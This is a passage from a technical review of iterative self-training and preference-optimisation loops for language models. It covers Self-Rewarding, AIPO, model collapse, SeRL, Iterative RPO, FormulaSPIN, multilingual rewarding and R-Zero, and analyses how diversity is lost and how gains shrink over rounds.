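Each round of the full method trains the model twice, so two rounds need as many training runs as four rounds of the baseline. They also need more sampling, because the full method generates 21 answers per prompt in each round. If the baseline generates seven, two rounds of the full method produce 50% more answers than four rounds of the baseline.

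The initial model's answers account for 5.8 of the 8.0 points by which the full method beat Self-Rewarding. The advantage was 12.5 points on Qwen2.5-7B, 3.1 on Llama-3.1-70B and almost nothing on the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2. A stronger outside judge improved both methods, so good labels still matter even when there is a wide gap between training answers. Wang and colleagues say their method would fail if ordinary Self-Rewarding produced no improvement.

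The baseline still gained 2.4 points in its fourth round, even though the score gap was by then a small fraction of its original size. Convergence may have slowed this run, but it did not stop it, although the paper describes convergence as causing training to collapse.

Old answers contain mistakes that the current model may no longer make, so lowering the probability of those answers further does little to correct the mistakes it still makes. T-SPIN's historical term has the same drawback. Still, the contrast between two answers can matter more than how good either is. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports strong gains from preference data written by weak models, and the chosen and rejected answers in its datasets had low similarity.

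### Similar pairs and longer answers

In *AIPO*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared pairs written by Mistral-7B-Instruct with pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset, which other models wrote. The average similarity between chosen and rejected answers was 0.86 for Mistral's own pairs and 0.64 for the UltraFeedback pairs. Mistral's chosen and rejected answers also had nearly equal log probabilities (−107.8 and −110.4), while those from UltraFeedback averaged −361.5 and −461.1.

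Training on the more similar pairs still produced a better model. When PairRM, a separate reward model, ranked both sets, one round of DPO gave a length-controlled win rate of 23.7 per cent with the model's own answers and 20.8 per cent with the outside ones, probably because a model's own answers contain the mistakes it currently makes. Training on its own answers also made the model wordier. Its answers averaged 2,198 characters, against 1,623, and grew longer with further rounds.

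Shen and colleagues suggest that DPO overestimates the gradient when two answers are similar and both very probable. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who describe a vanishing gradient. The formula supports Wang and colleagues, since every pair starts with weight ½ and similar answers give a small $g$. But a small $g$ also makes the margin grow slowly, so the weight stays near ½ and the loss keeps pushing the two answers apart. If the answers are equally good, training reinforces whatever feature decided the ranking, which will often be length. Answers can therefore grow longer without an unusually large gradient.

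The AIPO loss accounts for which answer is already more probable under the reference model. It replaces the usual margin $m$ with $m - \alpha\beta d$, where $\alpha$ is a positive constant and $d$ is the chosen answer's log probability under the reference model minus the rejected one's. If $\alpha\beta$ is 0.05, a pair starts with a weight of 0.73 when $d$ is 20 and 0.27 when $d$ is −20. Long answers usually have lower log probabilities, so this acts partly as a length penalty. A second term keeps the chosen answer's probability from falling. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AIPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 46.2 per cent with answers of 1,977 characters. SPPO, another iterative method, reached 38.8 per cent with slightly longer answers, using the same prompt source and ranker.

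### Higher accuracy with less variety

A model's answers can also lose variety when every label comes from an answer key. Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on four tasks: common-sense questions (CSQA), GSM8K, MATH and short Python programs (MBPP). The first of five rounds was supervised training on the datasets' own solutions. In each later round, the model wrote 50 answers per problem and was trained on them using one of three methods: imitating the correct answers, DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, or alternating between the two. The table shows the best accuracy Mistral-7B reached with each method.

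| Pass@1 (%) | After round 1 | Imitation | DPO | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 73.4 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 79.6 |
| GSM8K | 61.8 | 68.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| MATH | 13.9 | 15.4 | 15.3 | 17.6 |
| MBPP | 35.2 | 35.8 | 37.0 | 36.4 |

Accuracy generally levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. Over the same rounds, Wu and colleagues measured the variety of Mistral's answers by the share of distinct word sequences, the distance in meaning between answers (using sentence embeddings) and, for GSM8K, the share of distinct equations. All three fell with every round.

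Some loss of variety is inevitable, because a more accurate model gives fewer different wrong answers. But variety also fell among the correct answers, so the model was losing alternative ways to reach the right result.

A toy example shows how this can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose 60 per cent of problems can be solved only with algebra and the rest only with a diagram, and the right method always works. A model that uses each method half the time has a pass@1 of 50 per cent and a pass@4 of 94 per cent. If training makes it use algebra 95 per cent of the time, pass@1 rises to 59 per cent and pass@4 falls to 67 per cent.

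The model then has much less to learn from in the next round. A problem gives a preference pair only if its sampled answers include both a right and a wrong one. With four samples per problem, the share of problems that give a pair falls from 88 to 19 per cent, because the model nearly always solves the algebra problems and nearly always fails the others.

Wu and colleagues gave the round-1 model up to 64 attempts at each problem that it had missed but a later model solved. It solved nearly all of them, which they interpret as evidence that the loop mainly improves the selection of answers the model could already produce. The CSQA result is weak evidence for this, because each question has five options and 64 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. The GSM8K result is better evidence, since a random number is rarely correct. The study did not track how pass@k changed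 from round to round.

They also tested the models trained on GSM8K on algebra problems from MATH, which have five difficulty levels. Imitation and the alternating loop lowered overall accuracy, while DPO raised it. But DPO widened the gap between the easiest and hardest levels, and Wu and colleagues conclude that it fits simple problems at the expense of complex ones. Their measure can't establish that, because it divides the gap by accuracy on the easiest level. If accuracy rose from 40 to 50 per cent on the easiest problems and from 10 to 12 per cent on the hardest, the measure would get worse even though the model had improved on both.

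Less variety doesn't always mean worse performance on unfamiliar problems. When Wu and colleagues ran the alternating loop on Llama-2-70B, variety fell but accuracy on MATH rose. That run trained only a small set of added parameters, so the model's size may not be the only reason for this result. Diversity measures can also fail to predict a decline in longer runs.

### Training on unselected output

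Research on model collapse describes a related loss of variety in models trained on generated data that hasn't been filtered for quality. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed that rare content disappears first. Later generations of models produce output with little variety and little resemblance to the original data.

One cause is that every dataset is finite. If an expression has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 examples has a 37 per cent chance of missing it. If it is missing, a model that fits the sample exactly will never produce it, so later generations cannot recover it.

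Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Training on the original articles gave a perplexity of 34. When each generation trained only on text from the one before, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. It rose only slightly when they kept a random tenth of the original data, although that run also made ten passes over the data instead of five. Both runs generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so the models probably lost unusual text faster than they would have with ordinary sampling.

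Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when old data stay in the training set. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories, each from scratch. Replacing the data with newly generated stories in every generation made the models worse. Adding the new stories to all the earlier ones, including the originals, kept the test loss level or lowered it. Dataset growth alone does not explain this, because purely synthetic sets of the same size still made the models worse, though more slowly.

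Their analysis of linear models explains the difference. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, generation $i$ supplies only $1/i$ of the data, and the squared error it adds is proportional to $1/i^2$. The sum $1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots$ never exceeds 1.65, so the total stays bounded, though it need not be small. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on a large accumulation of synthetic data can do worse than one trained only on the real data.

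### Selecting output by preference

In a preference loop, a ranking rule decides which answers to favour. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a simple version of this. In each round, the model produces several candidates, a chooser picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward, and the next model learns to imitate the picks. With many candidates, the new distribution is

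$$p_{t+1}(y) = \frac{p_t(y)\,e^{r(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

The mean of $e^r$ then rises in each round by the variance of $e^r$ divided by that mean. Suppose three answers start out equally likely and have $e^r$ values of 1, 2 and 4.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the best answer (%) | 33 | 57 | 76 | 88 | 94 |
| Average of $e^r$ | 2.33 | 3.00 | 3.48 | 3.74 | 3.87 |

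The gains are 0.67, 0.48, 0.26 and 0.13. They shrink because each round makes the answers more alike, even though the reward never changes and the chooser makes no systematic errors. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the variance eventually falls to zero and only the answers with the highest reward remain. If several answers tie for the highest reward, they keep their original proportions. In practice, each round has a finite number of samples, so chance could eliminate some of the tied answers.

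This result carries over to preference training better than the work on unselected data, because the formula above is the solution to the DPO problem with $\beta = 1$. The work on unselected data carries over less well because DPO doesn't fit the model to the distribution of its samples, so an answer missing from one round's data need not disappear. If the reward stays fixed, every round trains to the exact optimum and the previous model serves as the reference, then $t$ rounds at a given $\beta$ are equivalent to one round at $\beta/t$. Three rounds at 0.1 therefore allow as much drift as one round at 0.033. Real rounds usually stop well short of the optimum, which slows the loss of variety. The reward also changes when the model judges itself. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses preferences that change along with the model, and lists drifting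 preferences and loss of diversity among the risks.

### Keeping the answers varied

Fresh prompts are one remedy. Shen and colleagues had the model write new prompts in the style of UltraFeedback, and one round of training on these gave a length-controlled win rate of 26.0 per cent, against 23.7 with the original prompts. A project with few prompts may therefore be able to generate its own. But new prompts don't prevent answers from converging, since Wang and colleagues' Self-Rewarding baseline used different prompts in each round and its score gap still shrank ninefold. Fresh data from users may not prevent it either. *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (2026) describes a system that suggests opening messages to chatbot users. Versions trained on more recent user data produced more useful suggestions, but the suggestions gradually became less diverse.

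Mixing in human data has stronger support, at least when models train by imitation. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if part of the training data always comes from the original distribution, the reward still ends above its starting level and the drift can stay bounded. When the chooser picks one of four candidates, their bound holds only if selected output makes up less than a quarter of the data. They also ran the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with a classifier's confidence as the reward. When the generator trained only on selected images, it produced some classes increasingly often. With two real images for every selected one, the classes stayed roughly balanced and the reward still rose before levelling off.

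*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect the loop when an attacker had tampered with the selection. The evidence that real data helps is also weaker for preference training. DICE trained Zephyr on equal numbers of original and new pairs, and the model's win rate still fell in the third round.

A loop could also select for variety directly, by choosing the least typical of the answers that score near the top, much as Meta-Rewarding chooses the shortest. None of the preference loops described here has tested such a rule. A ranking rule can reduce variety without anyone intending it, as in the CIFAR-10 run, which became unbalanced even though its reward did not refer to classes. Human raters may also reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that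 they favour answers to which a base model assigns high probability, even among equally correct ones, and more ratings would not remove that bias.

A group of models can also preserve variety that one model would lose. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) trained groups of models on their own combined output for ten rounds, with the total amount of data fixed. Performance held up best with an intermediate number of models, and that number increased with the number of rounds. Replacing some of the generated text with real data in each round helped groups of every size, but the differences between groups narrowed as the number of models grew.

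## Starting from little: 500 maths problems, low-resource languages and specialised tasks

The loops described so far had thousands of prompts, and many also started with human answers or ratings. *SeRL*, the majority-vote method, simulates scarcer data by starting from only 500 maths problems. Over three rounds, it raised a small model's accuracy from 47.6 to 52.6 per cent, while a self-rewarding loop starting from the same problems lowered it to 32.7. Better labels may not fully explain this difference, because the two methods also train the model in different ways, and accuracy also fell under a third method that had a full answer key.

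### Writing problems from 500 seeds

The seeds are 500 questions, spread evenly over the difficulty levels of the MATH training set, without their answers. Each round uses 7,500 problems, so over three rounds the model has to write about 45 problems for every seed. It does this in small batches:

1. A prompt asks the model to act as a maths teacher and shows it eight problems, of which two are seeds and six are problems it wrote earlier. The model writes a ninth without solving it.
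2. Filters remove problems that are shorter than 3 words or longer than 150, that contain words such as "graph" or "picture", or that closely resemble an existing problem.
3. The model solves each remaining problem 16 times and takes a majority vote. The problem stays only if between 20 and 80 per cent of the attempts gave the winning answer, which means 4 to 12 of the 16.
4. The model trains on these attempts for one step, and the updated model writes the next batch.

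The similarity filter uses ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The problem "A train travels 60 miles in 2 hours. What is its average speed?" has 13 words. A copy with both numbers changed shares 11 of them and scores 0.85, which is above the limit of 0.7, so the filter removes it.

SeRL trains with Reinforce++, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, instead of DPO. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it agrees with the majority and 0 otherwise. The algorithm subtracts the batch's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. If 60 per cent of the answers in a batch agree with their majorities, those answers get +0.82 and the rest get −1.22, apart from a small penalty for drifting away from the initial model.

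Most of the examples in the writing prompt are the model's own, so the problems could get worse from round to round. The researchers had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rate them out of five. The average was 3.6 in the first round and 3.5 in the next two, compared with 3.7 for the seeds, so ratings did not decline steadily over the three rounds. The generated problems were shorter than the seeds (about 60 tokens against 78) and varied much less in length, so they seem somewhat more uniform than real ones.

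Much of the gain depended on the filters. With all of them, the model scored 52.6 per cent on MATH-500, a test set of 500 problems. The score was 48.8 without the similarity filter, 48.0 without the keyword filter and 47.6, the starting value, without the length filter. Without the difficulty limits in step 3, it fell to 11.6 because the model learned to give one wrong answer consistently.

### Results by round

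The researchers compared SeRL with two preference loops. In the self-rewarding loop, the model wrote 7,500 new problems per round from the same 500 seeds and scored its own answers out of five. The other loop, Iterative RPO, used all 7,500 MATH training problems with their correct answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

| Accuracy (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
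| Llama-3.2-3B, self-rewarding | 47.6 | 42.4 | 38.3 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Iterative RPO | 47.6 | 44.0 | 42.9 | 42.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SeRL | 47.6 | 48.6 | 50.4 | 52.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, self-rewarding | 74.2 | 72.6 | 73.8 | 71.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Iterative RPO | 74.2 | 71.4 | 74.0 | 72.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SeRL | 74.2 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 75.8 |

With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about 2 points. The collapse of the self-rewarding loop on Llama is far too large to be due to chance, but none of the changes on Qwen is clearly different from zero.

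The researchers also tested the models on four other sets of maths problems. For SeRL on Llama, average accuracy across all five sets rose from 47.3 per cent to 52.8 after the first round and 54.7 after the second, then stayed at 54.7 after the third, even though MATH-500 accuracy was still improving. Three more rounds changed the average by no more than 0.2 points. Most of the total gain came from TabMWP, a set of problems about tables, where accuracy rose from 46.4 to 70.6 per cent. On Qwen, the self-rewarding loop's average rose from 69.3 to 70.3 per cent over two rounds and then dropped to 67.4, much like the judge-based loops on chat prompts.

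*SeRL* also claims to match reinforcement learning on a full set of problems and answers. After one round of training, Llama averaged 52.8 with SeRL and 53.8 with the full set, so the claim is roughly right. SeRL's lead in later rounds is weaker evidence, because the full-set baseline trained for only one round.

Another run shows how much the shortage of prompts lowered scores. The researchers kept the majority vote but used the 7,500 real MATH problems instead of generated ones. After one round, the average score was 54.6 for Llama, 1.7 points higher than with generated problems; for Qwen, it was 0.3 points higher. A second round on generated problems made up the difference for both models, so in this setting more computing could compensate for missing prompts.

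### How accurate the two rewards were

For each MATH-500 problem, the researchers marked 16 answers with each reward and compared the marks with those from the answer key. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two sets of marks match and close to 0 when they are unrelated. On Llama, the average similarity was 0.75 for the majority vote and 0.17 for the model's own judgement.

The judge's prompt does not explain this weakness. The original self-rewarding rubric did not directly test whether an answer was correct, but SeRL rewrote it for mathematics so that an answer earns the fourth point only if all its calculations are accurate. The 3-billion-parameter model could not apply this version. With Qwen, the judge's scores were closer to the answer key, which is consistent with the much smaller decline.

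The vote's mean absolute error was 0.30. If right and wrong count as +1 and −1, as the published error figures suggest, the vote marked about 15 per cent of answers incorrectly. That is surprisingly few for a model that solves less than half of the problems on its first try, and it is possible because the vote marks many answers correctly even when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose a wrong answer gets five of the 16 votes, the right answer gets three and the other eight attempts give eight different wrong answers. The vote then marks the first five attempts as right and the next three as wrong, which are both errors, but it correctly marks the last eight as wrong.

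Half the marks in this example are right, but training would still reinforce the wrong answer. A judge-based loop can at least prefer a correct answer that the model rarely gives, provided the judge recognises it as correct.

### Labels or training method

The self-rewarding loop and SeRL differ in their reward and how they train. The runs on Llama make it possible to roughly separate the effects of these two differences. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy after one round, with dashes for combinations the researchers did not run.

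| Source of labels | DPO or a variant | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own judgement | 42.4 | – |
| Majority vote | – | 49.8 |
| Answer key | 44.0 | 49.7 |

The last row is the most informative because both runs used the same 7,500 problems and correct answers. Reinforcement learning still finished 5.7 points ahead, and only it improved on the starting score of 47.6, so a shortage of labels cannot explain the difference. In the right-hand column, replacing the answer key with a vote made no difference.

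Poor labels matter more in later rounds. The self-rewarding loop was 1.6 points behind Iterative RPO after the first round and 9.8 points behind after the third. SeRL finished another 10.1 points above Iterative RPO. About half of the final gap between SeRL and the self-rewarding loop could come from the labels and half from the training method. This split is approximate, because each method was run once and Iterative RPO also used real maths problems and an extra loss term. A better test would run DPO on pairs from a majority vote, as *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* does, with the same seeds and models.

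The reinforcement-learning runs probably benefit from fresher data. A SeRL round has about 470 steps, and the current model generates new answers at each one. In a DPO round, the model generates all its answers at the start, so by the end it is training on answers from an older version of itself.

The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm also matters. With SeRL's prompts and votes, Reinforce++ scored 48.6, 50.4 and 52.6 on MATH-500 over the three rounds, while GRPO, a widely used alternative, scored 50.4, 49.2 and 48.6. The researchers attribute this to GRPO's less stable estimates. Another problem may be that GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same problem. If a majority has 4 of 16 votes, each of those answers gets a value of +1.73. If it has 12, each gets +0.58. The total push towards the majority answer is the same in both cases, although a majority of 4 is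 much less trustworthy. With Reinforce++, every majority answer in a batch gets the same value, so a majority of 12 produces three times the push of a majority of 4. Chance could still account for some of the 4-point gap in the third round.

### Iterative RPO with an answer key

Iterative RPO's decline is surprising because the original experiment was a success. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, had the model write 20 to 30 solutions to every training problem and paired solutions that reached the correct answer with ones that did not. They then trained on

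$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

where $|y_w|$ is the length of the chosen solution and $\alpha = 1$. The second term rewards the model for giving the chosen solution a high probability, which DPO alone does not require. The table shows the results for Llama-2-70B-Chat.

| Accuracy (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
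| GSM8K | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| MATH | 12.5 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 20.8 | – |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 | – |

The gains on GSM8K shrank with each round, from 17.5 points to 4.9, 3.1 and 0.5, although every label came from an answer key. Pang and colleagues take this as a sign of an upper limit, especially because they reused the same problems throughout. Fresh answers still helped, as a second round reached 78.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.8 per cent for a single round with twice as many pairs.

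On ARC, the model also stopped giving any incorrect answers to many questions, so the number of usable pairs fell from about 20,000 to 11,000 and then 5,000 over three rounds. The training set had 7,700 questions. At the same rate, a project with 500 questions would have only about 325 pairs by the third round.

The SeRL researchers suspect that the added term caused the decline in their own runs by making the model overfit the chosen solutions. Another of their experiments supports this. Training Llama-3.2-3B only to imitate its own correct solutions lowered its MATH-500 score from 47.6 to 44.6, close to Iterative RPO's 44.0 after one round. Imitating the majority-vote solutions also gave 44.6, so here too it made no difference whether the labels came from an answer key or a vote. Imitating solutions from a stronger maths model raised the score to 49.0.

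However, the same term added 11 points in the original GSM8K experiment, where DPO without it reached only 61.8 per cent after one round. The self-rewarding loop had no such term and still declined further than Iterative RPO. The starting model may be a better explanation. Llama-2-70B-Chat solved only 12.5 per cent of MATH problems, so its correct solutions were probably better than its usual attempts. Llama-3.2-3B was already much better at these problems and may have had little left to learn from its own solutions.

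On MATH, Pang and colleagues trained on about 75,000 pairs per round and used held-out problems to decide when to stop. The SeRL version used the best and worst of four sampled answers per problem, which gives at most 7,500 pairs. Its decline is evidence that an answer key does not guarantee improvement, but Pang and colleagues' original method might have done better on the same models.

### Medicine, law and science

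The SeRL simulation removes prompts and answers but not the model's knowledge of mathematics. Both models were pretrained on a great deal of mathematical text, and the researchers note that Qwen-2.5 had already been trained extensively on MATH data. The results may not carry over to fields missing from the pretraining text.

A smaller SeRL experiment simulated a shortage of both questions and answers, using 500 medical exam questions from the MedQA dataset as seeds and no other outside material. The comparison models trained on the full set of 10,200 questions with correct answers. The models were scored against the answer keys of three medical test sets. On the MedQA test, Llama-3.2-3B improved from 53.4 per cent to 56.9 with SeRL and 57.2 with the full set. Qwen-2.5-7B improved from 58.2 per cent to 59.1 with SeRL and 59.4 with the full set. *SeRL* gives only final scores for medicine,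 so it is unclear how many rounds helped.

The SeRL paper acknowledges that majority voting does not suit writing tasks or mathematical proofs, and suggests turning other questions into multiple choice. But with five options, the lower difficulty limit of 20 per cent would never remove a question, even if the model answered at random, because at least one option must get four or more of the 16 votes, which is 25 per cent. The limit would have to be higher for questions with fewer options, and even then the model's answers could agree because of a common misconception.

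Legal work often calls for long written arguments, which have no final answer to count. A stronger model could supply the labels instead. *LegalDrill* (2026), which concerns legal reasoning in small language models, describes iterative DPO as a loop in which the current model produces preference pairs by interacting with an environment or a stronger teacher. With a teacher, the loop no longer depends on the small model's judgement, but the teacher must know the law in question. The SeRL runs offer only indirect evidence for law. After three rounds of training on mathematics, Llama's score on humanities questions rose from 26.7 to 28.1 per cent, which the researchers attribute mainly to law questions that require logical reasoning.

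Iterative RPO improved a model's results for three rounds on ARC, a set of school-level multiple-choice science questions. The training used thousands of these questions with correct answers. A research group with 200 unresolved questions about a new material would have far fewer questions and no answer key.

### Spreadsheet formulas

In some specialised tasks, a program can check answers even when experts cannot supply more of them. *Formula SPIN* (Xie, 2026) uses such a check to adapt SPIN to spreadsheet formulas. The model receives a table and a request in plain English, and must write a formula that a spreadsheet can run.

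The original SPIN always rejects the model's answer, which is a problem when more than one formula is correct. If the reference is SUM(A1:A5) and the model writes A1+A2+A3+A4+A5, SPIN trains the model away from a correct formula. In another example, the longer version may be the reference and the shorter one the rejected answer, so the two updates conflict. Xie estimates that 15 to 20 per cent of the generated formulas were written differently from the reference but gave the same result.

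FormulaSPIN keeps the reference as the chosen answer but runs both formulas before training:

- If the generated formula fails to run or is identical to the reference, the pair has no weight.
- If it runs and gives a different result, the pair has full weight.
- If it gives the same result in a different form, the pair has a small weight, equal to 0.25 times the share of such pairs among all the pairs kept.

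The small weight is meant to teach the model the usual way of writing a formula without heavily penalising correct alternatives. Xie trained Llama-3.1-8B this way for four rounds after ordinary supervised training. Exact match counts a formula only if it matches the reference, while execution accuracy counts any formula that gives the same result.

| Score (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
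|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormulaSPIN, exact match | 68.2 | 70.1 | 72.5 | 74.1 | 74.9 |
| FormulaSPIN, execution accuracy | 81.1 | 82.5 | 84.7 | 86.9 | 87.1 |
| Plain SPIN, exact match | 68.2 | 68.5 | 71.9 | 71.1 | 70.6 |

FormulaSPIN improved in all four rounds and then levelled off. On a second test set taken from real spreadsheets, exact match rose from 63.4 to 69.1 per cent over the four rounds and stayed within 0.2 points of that for two more rounds. Plain SPIN peaked in the second round and had dropped 1.3 points by the fourth. A drop of that size is probably not due to chance, since there were more than 10,000 test formulas. The first-round comparison is less reliable because Xie gives FormulaSPIN's score as 70.1 in the main results but 68.5 in the comparison with plain SPIN.

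The levelling off was partly deliberate, because Xie slowed the last round with a lower learning rate and a higher $\beta$, as in the original SPIN experiment. There were also fewer mistakes to train on. About 11.5 per cent of the generated formulas ran but gave a wrong result in the first round, compared with about 9.9 per cent in the fourth.

Much of the gain in exact match comes from matching the style of the references. When Xie gave no weight to formulas that produced the right result in a different form, execution accuracy still reached 86.9 per cent, but exact match was only 70.1 per cent. Giving those formulas a small weight therefore added nearly 5 points to exact match and almost nothing to execution accuracy. Xie also inspected 500 of the references and found that 18.3 per cent could be shorter or more idiomatic.

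Xie credits part of the improvement to a weight that adapts as the model learns. But based on the published shares of each kind of formula, the weight would have risen only from about 0.13 to 0.14 over the run. The adaptive weight gave 74.9 per cent exact match, against 72.3 for a fixed weight of 0.10. Such a small difference in weight seems unlikely to account for 2.6 points.

Running a formula on only one table can also miss errors. MAX(A1:A5) and A5 give the same result whenever A5 holds the largest value, so the loop would then treat a wrong formula as a correct alternative. Testing each formula on several copies of the table with different numbers would catch many of these cases.

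The dataset has 70,799 pairs of requests and formulas, three quarters of them for training, so the task is specialised but its data are not scarce by SeRL's standard. T-SPIN's savings in annotated data also came from a run with 50,000 examples. Xie's claim of scarcity applies better to formulas with five or more functions, which are rarer and harder. Execution accuracy on these rose by 11 points over the run, mostly in the second and third rounds. The loop had two outside signals throughout: a human-written formula for every request, and a program that could run both that formula and the model's.

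### Weaker languages

For many languages, good answers and preference data are scarce while the same model performs well in English. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding for Multilingual Self-improving*, turned that gap into a source of labels. Their method assumes that the model's English answer is better than its answer in another language:

1. The model answers the same request in English and, for example, in German.
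2. It translates the English answer into German and the German answer into English.
3. For the German request, the translated English answer is chosen and the original German one is rejected. For the English request, the original English answer is chosen and the translation from German is rejected.
4. The model trains on both kinds of pair with the Iterative RPO loss, and the cycle repeats.

As in SPIN, the label depends on where an answer came from, and nobody scores the answers. The only outside input to the pairs was 1,000 English prompts, which the researchers translated into the other languages with Google Translate. They ran two rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table gives win rates on a translated version of AlpacaEval, as judged by GPT-4.

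| Win rate (%) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 24.9 | 30.1 | 34.1 |
| Spanish | 18.1 | 21.8 | 21.2 |
| French | 14.2 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| German | 8.7 | 16.9 | 16.0 |
| Russian | 7.8 | 18.0 | 19.3 |
| Average | 14.7 | 20.9 | 22.2 |

The first round added 6.1 points on average and the second added 1.3. Scores for German and Spanish fell slightly in the second round, but by less than the margin of error. With GPT-4o as the judge, the average rose from 19.8 to 31.0 and then to 32.0, so the smaller gain in the second round does not depend on one judge.

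A check of the labels before training helps to explain the pattern. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 100 pairs in each language, and it agreed with the label on 57 per cent of the Spanish pairs and 74 per cent of the Russian ones. If GPT-4 is right, the wrong labels cancelled out some of the correct ones, leaving a net training signal of 14 per cent of full strength for Spanish and 48 per cent for Russian. After the first round, the model's German and Russian had caught up somewhat and the labels for those languages became less accurate, so the method's own gains weaken the signal it trains on.

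Models that were weaker in other languages kept improving for longer. Llama-2-7B-Chat was almost unusable in Russian, German and French, and the second round added as much as the first. Its average rose from 3.4 to 5.3 per cent in the first round and to 7.2 per cent in the second. These scores are still very low, and two rounds are too few to show when the gains would have stopped.

Part of the improvement came from answering in the right language, which Llama-3 often failed to do. Training it to imitate its own translated English answers, without rejected ones, raised the Russian win rate from 7.8 to 15.9 per cent, which was most of the gain from the first preference round. But imitation lowered the English score by 3 points, while the preference loop raised it by 9. English improved even though its chosen answers were the model's own, probably because the translated answers were clearly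 worse and the model could learn to avoid them. With GPT-4o as the evaluator, the gain in English was about half as large.

The maths results are firmer because they were scored against an answer key. In a separate run on translated GSM8K prompts, average accuracy in the five training languages rose by 10.3 points in the first round and 1.3 in the second. Over both rounds, English rose only from 70 to 72 per cent, while Spanish rose from 45.6 to 64.0. The model could evidently do much of this arithmetic already and was learning to do it in Spanish. In the chat runs, scores on a multilingual version of MMLU barely changed, which also suggests that the loop spread existing knowledge between languages and added little new knowledge.

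The by-round results above cover only English, Spanish, French, German and Russian, none of which is a low-resource language. The maths run gives some evidence for languages with less text. Accuracy rose by an average of 16.2 points in five languages that were absent from its training data, including Swahili, Bengali and Thai. This is encouraging for problems whose answer is a number. Long answers are harder because the loop relies on the model to translate its English answers into the target language. Yang and colleagues list flaws in these translations as a limitation even for the languages they used. In a language the model can barely write, the chosen answer could be a fluent English answer translated into broken sentences, and a reader of that language would have to check whether it was better than the rejected one.

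## What happens in longer runs

Most of the loops described so far stopped after three to five rounds, which is long enough to see the gains shrink but often too short to see what follows. The longer experiments mostly use reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Accuracy eventually fell in most of them, in some cases even when the reward came from an answer key or a set of tests.

### R-Zero: one copy writes questions and another answers them

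SeRL started from 500 problems and trained on majority votes. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without the problems as well. They made two copies of one base model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers them, and trained them in turn:

1. The Challenger writes questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. Reinforcement learning rewards the Challenger for questions that split the Solver's answers.
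2. The updated Challenger writes 8,000 questions. The Solver answers each one ten times, and its most frequent answer becomes the label.
3. A question stays in the training set only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the label.
4. The Solver trains on these questions, with a reward for matching the label.

If $p$ is the share of answers that agree with the most frequent one, a question earns the Challenger

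$$r = 1 - 2\,\big|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big|$$

The reward is 1 when half of the answers agree, 0.6 when seven in ten agree and 0 when all of them do. A penalty discourages repetition, so if close variants of one question make up a fifth of a batch, the reward for each falls by 0.2. For Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, removing this penalty lowered the final average on seven maths benchmarks from 49.1 to 45.8 per cent. Removing the filter in step 3 instead lowered it to 47.4 per cent.

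This formula rewards disagreement whatever the cause. A Solver asked how many days there are from Monday to Friday might answer "4" half the time and "5" the other half, and the question would earn the highest reward because it is ambiguous. Hard questions also split the answers, and the most frequent answer to them is more likely to be wrong. A successful Challenger therefore tends to make the labels less accurate. VentureBeat reports that label accuracy in R-Zero, judged against a stronger model's answers, fell from 79 per cent in the first round to 63 per cent in the third.

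The 4-billion-parameter model's maths average rose from 42.6 per cent to 48.1, 48.4 and 49.1 over three rounds, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. Smaller models peaked earlier, and one with 0.6 billion parameters did best after a single round.

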